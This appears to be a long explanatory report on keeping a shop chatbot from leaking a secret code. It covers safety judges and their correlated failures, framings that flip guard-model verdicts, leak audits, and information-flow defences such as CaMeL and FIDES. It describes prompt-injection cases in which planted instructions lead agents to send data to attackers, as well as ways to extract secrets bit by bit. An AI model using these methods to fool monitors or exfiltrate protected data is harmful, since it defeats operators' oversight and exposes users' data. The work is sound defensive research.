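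Self-preference may matter less for a filter, because it checks whether a reply reveals a code, not whether the reply is good. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, offers more relevant evidence and found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards their own model family. The shop should therefore worry less about favouritism than about disguises that both its chatbot and its judge fail to recognise.

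### Panels of judges

An operator can combine the verdicts of several judges. If three judges each miss 5% of leaks independently, a majority vote misses about 0.7%. If their errors are correlated, knowing the correlation between each pair of judges is not enough to calculate the benefit. Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models are all wrong.

The table gives the possible miss rates for three judges that each miss 5% of leaks.

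| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 between each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Block if most judges object | 0.7% | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| Block if any judge objects | 0.01% | 0.25% to 2.6% |

The low end of the majority row occurs if, whenever two judges miss the same leak, the third misses it too. The high end occurs if no judge ever misses a leak alone but all three rarely miss the same one, and voting is then worse than using one judge. Blocking a reply when any judge objects always stops at least as many leaks as voting or using one judge, but the judges' false alarms can add up. If each judge wrongly blocks 1% of the shop's 100,000 monthly replies, the panel could wrongly block as many as 3,000.

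Shared failures are more common than pairwise correlations predict. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model based on all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even with 67 judges, no voting rule would catch a leak that all of them missed.

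Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Here k is the number of judges and r̄ is their average pairwise error correlation. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

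All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some answers counted as wrong were reasonable minority views. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

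The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge did better than the panel. But an operator relying on a single judge would have to know in advance which one was best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on one of the other datasets but scored only 68.3% on this one. A panel can protect an operator from choosing a weak judge, even if it rarely does better than the best one.

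Adding many more judges doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same kinds of task. Choosing less similar judges helped more. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate models with less accurate but less similar ones raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

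In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding another family was more useful than adding another prompt. The panel still did better than every individual judge.

None of those tasks involved leaks or harmful replies, and correlations can change with the task and the error rate. The closest evidence on safety judging comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who combined three older judges into a jury. When comparing a pair of answers, one of these judges favoured the first and another favoured the second. The jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most individual judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

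A panel of judges can cancel out opposing biases but not shared ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that if every judge responds to the same misleading feature in the same way, the panel's verdict changes without any disagreement among the judges. If an operator sends only disputed cases to a human reviewer, the reviewer would never see those errors.

### Why might a judge fail differently from the generator?

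A judge only has to decide whether to approve a reply. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't have to answer the customer's question, keep a conversation going or please anyone. If a customer gets the chatbot to reveal the code by arguing that helpfulness requires it, that argument may not get the judge to approve the reply. An output-only judge sees the argument only if the chatbot repeats it.

Developers can also train a judge for one purpose and include attacks in its training. This can work well, as none of Zhou and colleagues' framings had a measurable effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The judges that the framings did mislead had different weaknesses. Without any framing, all eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the replies, although one was a crude keyword filter. Agreement between some of the language models was much higher, reaching 94.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

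Differences between types of check can be even more useful. Gandalf's three defences missed different attacks, and Anthropic's activation probe complemented an external classifier better than a second external classifier did.

However, specialised training does not guarantee that a judge will make different mistakes from a chat model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models and chat-model judges tended to be wrong on the same texts, even though they reach their verdicts differently. The chat models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even with more time to reason. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether this came from shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters. If the rubric or the human labels were at fault, replacing the judge would not help.

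The evidence supports only the claim that a judge shares some of the weaknesses of the model it checks. Any judge that reads untrusted text can in principle be manipulated, and most pairs of models share more errors than chance would produce. But an attack that works on the chatbot may well fail against the judge. An operator can measure the overlap by testing the judge on leaks that attackers have obtained from that chatbot.

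### Rigid towards the rules, but swayed by framing

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that judges do not easily follow new instructions, even though they can be swayed by misleading claims. The study tested 13 judges, including three trained specifically for safety, by changing the definition of "unsafe". One version allowed any mention of self-harm but prohibited any mention of sexual content. Another prohibited even neutral information about sensitive subjects. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15%.

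Removing the original definition barely changed accuracy. The judges seem to have relied on an idea of safety learned in training, which happened to match the definition. This could also lead judges from different companies to make the same mistakes. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others helped develop a common list of hazards, so a panel of their models might reach the same verdicts without applying the operator's policy.

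The judges could follow rules that did not conflict with their training. When the researchers declared that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified every text about sports correctly. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of the texts about dangerous subjects, which the rule counted as safe. Llama Guard also did poorly. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with two numbered classes and removed all mention of safety, the judges were more than twice as responsive to the new definitions.

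New facts helped only when a judge's assessment wasn't already firm. For prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, an explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. For prompts about regional terms, which many judges already had information about, explanations didn't consistently help. Irrelevant explanations did little harm in either case.

A judge can resist a new policy yet still be misled by how a reply is framed, because these affect different steps of its task. It first classifies the text, then decides whether that kind of text is allowed. A new policy is meant to change the second step, where training has left the judge with strong tendencies. A misleading frame changes the first by making a harmful reply resemble the refusals or lessons that were usually safe in the training data.

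The researchers describe a judge's learned view as a prior, a belief that new evidence has to overcome. Suppose training leads a judge to treat a question about wine as safe with odds of 50 to 1. If it gives a new ban on alcohol a weight of 10 to 1 in the other direction, the odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of "safe", and the judge passes the question despite the ban. Now suppose a harmful reply looks unsafe with odds of 3 to 1. If an opening refusal was five times as common in safe replies as in unsafe ones during training, adding one to the reply shifts the odds to 5 to 3 in favour of "safe", and the judge passes the reply. In both cases, the judge gives more weight to a learned association than to its written instructions.

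This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by measuring both faults in the same judges under the same conditions. Llama Guard shows signs of both faults, since it did poorly with the ball-sports rule and Llama Guard 4 responded strongly to a claimed educational setting. The shop's rule about discount codes probably resembles the ball-sports rule, because safety training does little to make a judge treat discount codes as safe or unsafe. The shop could still benefit from asking the judge whether a reply reveals the code, without using the word "unsafe".

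## How can anyone tell whether a judge is reliable?

Developers usually check a judge by running it on a standard test set labelled by people and reporting how often its verdicts match the labels. High agreement shows that the judge works on texts like those in the set. It is weak evidence of how well the judge will work once deployed, when it has to assess replies from a different chatbot, on other subjects and in other styles. Some users will also keep changing their approach until the judge passes a harmful reply.

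### Why can agreement be high in one study and near chance in another?

Judges can agree closely with people on ordinary replies. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used a majority vote of three language models to decide whether chatbot replies were harmful. The votes matched human labels about 94% of the time on a sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each of eight languages. Because half the sample was harmful, guessing would have matched 50% of the time, so the result corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

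*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., ICML, 2026) reports a very different result for replies to attacks. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly many times to automated searches for better wording. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. Hired annotators did about two thirds of the rating. The researchers reviewed 90 of these annotators' assignments and agreed with them on whether the reply was harmful 95% of the time.

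Four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, then classified a selection of 2,746 replies. Half were harmful, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

Accuracy depended on the combination of generator and attack. With direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Replies to direct requests were among the hardest to judge when they came from the Llama model but considerably easier when they came from the Gemma model, so an operator could not correct for the classifier's errors by adjusting for attack type alone.

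The judges' accuracy also depended on the topic. It averaged 70% on the 41 requests they handled best, which the researchers released as a more reliable benchmark. But the researchers chose them based on the judges' accuracy, so the same judges would probably do somewhat worse on new replies to those requests.

Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. Schwinn and colleagues showed this by calculating the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

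An operator also could not treat agreement among the judges as a sign that they were right. On some requests they were almost unanimous and usually wrong, as would happen if their errors were correlated. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three had all misjudged.

These figures come from an unusually difficult set of replies. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of the 6,642 replies (78%) harmless, although the paper mistakenly swaps the harmful and harmless percentages. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the test, and most plain refusals were left out. The human raters also assessed whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, and the judges' own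 rubrics may not use that standard. All four judges date from 2024.

The selection of replies helps explain how both studies can be right. Suppose that 90% of the replies in a test are easy, such as plain refusals and blatant instructions, and a judge classifies 99% of them correctly. On the other 10% it is right only 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.946

or about 95%. The test would make the judge look dependable, but someone trying to get past it would concentrate on the difficult replies, where it is barely better than a coin flip.

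A judge's false alarms can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Researchers often count an attack as a success if the judge flags any reply the attack produces. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one in a batch of 100. One of the five attack methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

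Results can also depend heavily on which judge researchers use. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (June 2026) compared several judges on 596 replies that people had labeled. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three chat models found between 6% and 65%. At least 81% of each judge's flags were correct, so someone who reviewed only the flagged replies would not have noticed how many harmful replies some judges missed. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that take several turns, found that two recent guard models differed by about 30% in how often they rated attacks on the same chatbots as successful.

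### What does disagreement between judges show?

Researchers can compare judges without collecting any human labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compares six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The judges read GPT-4o-mini's answers to 356 questions. Of these, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whether to hire someone. The other 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The judges decided whether each answer was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it refused, gave enough warnings and explained itself.

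On the safety of English answers, pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time about violence and related harms and 74% of the time about advice. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can compare more than two judges:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often pairs of judges disagreed, and D_e is how often they would have disagreed if the same verdicts had been shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.60 for violence but −0.04 for advice. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 75% of the time on advice by chance, because most of the verdicts were "safe".

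Much of the disagreement about advice may have come from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice. If five judges labeled every answer "safe" and a sixth labeled every answer "unsafe", pairs of judges would agree 67% of the time and alpha would be −0.2. A rubric that stated whether financial advice is a violation might resolve most of this disagreement. The judges agreed much more about visible features. For example, alpha was 0.90 for whether an answer about violence was a refusal.

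Raw agreement can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. When the researchers paraphrased the advice, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched 98.9% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 84.8%. But GPT-4o-mini's alpha was only 0.13, while Haiku's was 0.65, because GPT-4o-mini called almost everything safe. In *Reliability without Validity*, a comparison of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) likewise warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell texts apart. Alpha can mislead in the other direction, since a few disagreements can lower it sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. It is therefore best to report both.

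None of these measures shows which judge is right, because the study had no human labels. The researchers read some of the verdicts and found that Gemini was better at noticing what an answer contained than what it lacked. In one case it called a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which had no warning either. This weakness matters less to the shop, whose judge has to find a code that is present.

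### Testing a judge with edited texts

A tester can learn more by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes only when it should. RAND, an American research organisation, has published free software that automates this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of consistency and tests of discrimination. A consistency test changes a text's layout, wording or length but keeps its meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. A discrimination test rewrites the text so that the correct verdict changes. A judge needs to pass both, because one that called every text safe would pass the consistency tests without being able to tell safe texts from unsafe ones.

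The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Averaged over the tests, the judges gave the expected verdict 60.5% to 73.9% of the time on texts from HarmBench, and 63.5% to 78.8% of the time on texts from FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety. When an edit to a FORTRESS text reversed the correct verdict, the judges were right half the time on average. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, had the highest average on both benchmarks.

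These results are preliminary because each benchmark contributed only ten original texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits. Another model and a human reviewer checked them, but some apparent failures could still come from faulty edits.

The researchers also edited records of software agents at work to create 16 that broke the rules and 16 that did not. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed five of the 16 violations, while each of the other judges missed two. Gemini wrongly flagged four of the acceptable records, and the others flagged one each. With so few records, Opus's true miss rate could plausibly be from 11% to 59%.

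A person had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with writing them. An operator who asks a chat model to write test violations may have the same problem and get violations that are too mild.

### What do comparisons of guard models measure?

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares many of the guard models an operator might choose, including Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models are among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. The comparison uses 7,232 prompts from three public test sets and reports how much unsafe content each model catches, how much safe content it lets through and how long it takes. The company concludes that the best choice depends on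 which errors matter more to the operator.

The comparison covers only users' prompts. Some guard models also have a field for the chatbot's reply, which Artificial Analysis left empty. The results are therefore useful for choosing a model to screen customers' messages, but they give little indication of how well it would recognise a leak in a reply. gpt-oss-safeguard needs a policy, and Artificial Analysis wrote a single one for all three test sets, so the model's score depends partly on how well that policy matches the definitions each set's human labellers used.

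The headline score is an average F1, which depends on how common violations are. About 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat test set are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest (200 of 450) are unsafe. A guard model that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest but only 0.70 on ToxicChat. Both sets contain a far higher proportion of violations than a typical customer-service chatbot's traffic would.

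### What happens when violations are rare?

Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 contains a violation. A judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable exchanges. In a million exchanges:

- 100 contain a violation, and the judge catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are acceptable, and the judge wrongly flags about 5,000 of them.

The judge raises about 5,095 flags, of which 95 are right. Its precision is therefore under 2%. In general,

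precision = (v × c) / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

where v is the share of exchanges that contain a violation, c is the share of violations the judge catches, and f is its false positive rate. On a test set in which half the exchanges were violations, the same judge would have a precision of 99.5%. To make half of its flags correct in the live system, the operator would have to reduce its false positive rate from 0.5% to less than 0.01%.

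A judge with low precision can still be useful. If a flag only replaces a reply with a polite refusal, the judge stops 95 violations while disrupting one acceptable exchange in 200. If a person has to review every flag for a minute, the reviews will take about 85 hours.

Overall accuracy is almost meaningless here. The judge is right on 99.5% of exchanges, but software that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%.

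Rare violations also make the false negative rate hard to measure from live traffic. Suppose the shop's judge blocks 500 of 100,000 replies in a month. People check 200 of the blocked replies and find ten leaks, which suggests the judge caught about 25 in total. They also check 1,000 of the replies it passed and find one leak, which suggests about 100 got through. By these estimates, the judge missed 80% of leaks, but one leak in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with anything from about three to 550 leaks among all the replies it passed, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 96%. To measure it usefully, the shop needs to test the judge on a separate collection of known leaks.

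### How much does a clean audit prove?

The shop could also send its chatbot many prompts and look for leaks in the replies. Feng and Stiller studied how often such an audit misses a leak. They trained open models to memorize invented 16-character codes, then to refuse to reveal them.

An audit first needs a way to recognise a leak. Feng and Stiller compared six leakage judges on 26,854 stored outputs, 6,426 of which contained a planted code. They use "judge" for any automatic check. Three of the judges were text matchers that had the code, and the others were a keyword rule and two language models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-32B, which did not have it.

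This comparison cannot show how much having access to the secret helps a language model, since neither language model was given it. One of the text matchers applied the rule the researchers used to define a leak, so it was bound to be right every time. Llama Guard 3 judged only whether the exchange was safe in general, and a random-looking code doesn't necessarily look unsafe.

Feng and Stiller present the results as each judge's reported leak rate divided by the true rate. A judge can make many errors and still score 1, for example by missing 100 leaks and raising 100 false alarms. The detector that was right in 56% of its alarms was a separate pattern check, not one of these six judges.

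For the audit itself, the researchers wrote 4,096 prompts for each code by combining eight versions of four elements, such as the role the prompt described and the form of answer it requested. They ran every prompt on 48 combinations of code and model. In 30 of the 48, at least one prompt produced a leak. They could then calculate how often a smaller audit would have missed it. If w of the 4,096 prompts cause a leak, the chance that 256 prompts chosen at random include none of them is

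P(miss) = C(4096 − w, 256) / C(4096, 256)

where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before. If 50 prompts cause a leak, the audit misses them all about 4% of the time. If only one does, the audit misses it 93.75% of the time. Across the 30 leaking cases, an audit of 256 prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41%. Most of these misses come from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts caused a leak. To have a 95% chance of finding a single leaking prompt, an auditor would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096.

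When the auditor chose prompts similar to ones that had already caused a leak, it found many more leaking prompts in some cases. But it missed about as many cases entirely, because it had no successes to learn from until the first leak. An automated search that could also learn from near misses failed to extract 82% of the codes on average with 16 attempts per code, and 51% with 256. An audit that stopped after 16 attempts would therefore have made the models look much safer than one that continued to 256.

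Running the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time also changed the verdict for 342 of the 2,658 case-prompt pairs that leaked in either run. One case had a single leak, which appeared only in the batched run.

These audits tested models without a filter, but the same calculation applies to a chatbot with a judge. w is then the number of prompts that produce a leak the judge fails to block. A good judge makes w smaller, which makes the remaining failures harder to find.

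### Why is it harder to prove that nothing leaks?

Feng and Stiller also prove that, in general, finding a prompt that causes a leak is NP-complete and certifying that no permitted prompt does so is co-NP-complete. Both theorems assume that the auditor has a complete description of the model and a fixed, efficient rule for recognising a leak.

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Finding a leak is in NP because anyone given a leaking prompt can run the model on it and see the leak. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

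Feng and Stiller prove that finding a leak is this hard by constructing a model that reads its prompt as a list of true and false values. The model reveals the secret only if those values make a particular logical formula true. Finding a leaking prompt therefore means finding values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

For a problem in co-NP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". For example, a single leaking prompt refutes the claim that a model never leaks. If the claim is true, however, there may be no short proof that an auditor could check. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP. If every leak-free model had a short, quickly checkable proof that it never leaks, NP and co-NP would be the same, which most theorists doubt.

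NP-completeness no longer suggests that the worst cases take exponential time, because OpenAI released a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). But nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, so the worst cases may still be impractical to solve. The two theorems do not rely on the hypothesis, but the paper also derives a minimum time for certifying certain simplified models by assuming the hypothesis is true, so that result no longer rules out faster methods.

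The theorems concern the hardest possible models, including ones built to conceal a leak, and the shop's chatbot may be easier to analyse. Feng and Stiller describe some restricted models that an auditor can certify efficiently. For an ordinary chatbot, an operator can usually make only a statistical claim. If 256 prompts chosen at random from the 4,096 produced no leak, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 would produce one.

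### A testing procedure

The shop should first collect fresh replies from its own chatbot, including ordinary replies, harmless ones that mention discount codes, and real leaks in several forms. People should label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and at least two people should label a shared sample to measure how often they disagree. The shop should keep these replies out of the rubric and the judge's training.

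A rule of thumb helps decide how many replies to label. If a judge makes no errors on n cases, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. A judge that catches all of 60 leaks therefore probably misses fewer than 5% of leaks like them. To support a claim that its false positive rate is below 0.5%, it would have to judge 600 acceptable replies without a false alarm. These limits apply only to the kinds of reply in the sample, so a test on 60 plain leaks doesn't measure how well the judge catches leaks in riddles.

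The shop should then run the judge at least three times on each reply, with the live system's software and settings, to measure its noise floor. It should also count every verdict the software cannot read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists unreadable verdicts, and how the software handles them, among the things a reliability test should record. If the software releases a reply when it can't read the verdict, an unreadable verdict on a leak is a miss.

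The shop then runs paired tests, adding framing to each reply without changing what it discloses, and compares the flip rate with the noise floor. It cannot assume that published flip rates apply to its own judge. Most of the framings that Zhou and colleagues tried had little effect on most judges, but *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports framings that flipped between 57% and 100% of the verdicts of each chat-model judge tested. The shop should also pair each leak with a similar reply that reveals nothing, because a judge that blocks both has not detected the leak.

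Fixed tests can't show how the judge handles someone who learns from failure, so the shop also needs testers who can keep trying. They should see only what a customer would see, and record how many attempts they make and how long they spend. If they find nothing, the shop should report those figures with the result. Leaks that get past the judge can help improve it, but the shop then needs new leaks to test the improved version.

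Finally, the shop should report the judge's error rates at the threshold it will actually use. An AUROC or the best F1 over all thresholds doesn't show how many leaks the live filter will miss. The report should give separate error rates for each type of leak and each language, include the number of cases behind each rate, and convert the rates into expected errors per month. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the chatbot model, judge, rubric or threshold, because any of these changes can affect all the results.

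## What protects the content when the judge is wrong?

Even a judge that does well in every test will miss some leaks. An operator can limit the damage with measures that do not depend on a model's verdict, so that a customer who fools both the chatbot and the judge still doesn't get the secret.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

The shop put the discount code in its chatbot's instructions so that the chatbot could recognise employees who quote it. A small program can check the code instead. The chatbot passes on whatever the customer typed, and the program compares it with the stored code and returns "valid" or "invalid". The code then enters a conversation only when an employee who already knows it types it. No argument, riddle or private cipher can make the chatbot reveal the code to anyone else, provided the shop also keeps it out of any memory that conversations share.

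The checkout software should apply the discount itself when the program returns "valid". If the chatbot made that decision, a customer could talk it into giving the discount without learning the code.

The program should compare only whole codes. If it also answered questions about individual characters, 36 answers could identify a random six-character code. When it compares only whole codes, each wrong guess rules out just one possibility. For a code chosen at random from N possibilities, the chance that q different guesses include the right one is

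P(success) = q / N

With 56.8 billion possible codes, 5,000 guesses have about a 1 in 11 million chance of finding the right one. MAPLE-4827 is much weaker, because someone who knows it starts with MAPLE has only 10,000 combinations to try, and 5,000 guesses would succeed half the time.

Software can protect personal data by fetching a record only after an ordinary access check. If a customer asks about an order, the software should take their identity from the login and retrieve only their orders. If the chatbot could choose which account to open, a customer could get someone else's data by claiming to be that person.

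This approach fails when the model needs the protected content to do its work. A model can't summarise a confidential report without reading it, or plan a week around a medical appointment without knowing when the appointment is. Even a secret that stays outside the model can leak through decisions that depend on it. Suppose the shop lets customers haggle, and a program accepts any offer at or above a hidden minimum. If the minimum is one of 1,024 whole-dollar prices, a customer can find it in ten offers by halving the range each time.

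### Labels that a program enforces

Information-flow control is designed for systems that have to handle protected or untrusted content. Each piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines data, the result inherits the restrictions of every input. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a report, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a memo, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Before anything leaves the system, an ordinary program checks that

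recipients ⊆ permitted readers

meaning that everyone who would receive the data may read it. The program checks the label without interpreting the text, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. A riddle based on the report has the same label as the report.

Labels quickly become too restrictive when a model reads the data directly. Nobody can reliably trace which input words influenced a model's output, so after the model reads one restricted document, everything it writes must carry that document's restrictions. Two systems from 2025 address this by dividing the work between two models, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

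Debenedetti, the lead author of the SaTML competition paper, introduced one of these systems, CaMeL, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It doesn't see any emails, web pages or other outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results in labelled variables.
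3. When a step requires understanding outside text, the interpreter sends the text to a second model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, which the planning model doesn't see.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the post. But the post could make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the policy check would then have to block the message.

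*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner behind variable names. The planner may open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions. FIDES can also ask a second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it.

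Both systems assume that the user is trustworthy and that attacks come from outside data, but the shop's attacker is the user. FIDES normally treats replies to the user as harmless, so it would not stop the chatbot from telling a customer the code. The shop could check those replies too, but if the code were in the chatbot's context, every reply would be labeled "staff only", and the program would block even a reply about opening hours. The shop would have to hide the code in a variable that the chatbot can't read, so it would be back to using the comparison program. Information-flow control is more useful for an internal assistant that reads staff email and can send messages outside the company.

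### What does information-flow control cost?

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate tests, the number of attacks that succeeded.

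| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, however, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while an agent without protection completed 84%. Some of this loss is unavoidable because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy can't distinguish those from an attacker's instructions. A stronger model helps, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew to 16%.

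The zero in the last column depends on accurate labels. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real operator has to decide which data to distrust before seeing the attacks.

The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a more detailed policy with separate rules for individual actions and arguments.

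CaMeL's policy checks also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the checks on halved the number of completed banking tasks. Without them, CaMeL still prevents an attacker from changing the plan, but not from influencing the data that the plan sends out. An operator who wants to protect a secret should therefore look at task success with the checks on.

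Garby and colleagues also found two ways secrets can leak despite CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The other leak occurs when software reruns a failed program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can trigger unlimited reruns can recover the whole secret one bit at a time.

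Running CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to anticipate what will appear there. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on such tasks. Attackers could also use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch already in its plan.

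Other gaps come from the operator's choices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that CaMeL depends on correctly written policies and that several permitted transfers can combine into a harmful one.

### When one agent hands work to another

A label protects data only while it stays attached. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

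The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels on the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies on data, so the results show how well the system protects its plans but not how well it protects secrets.

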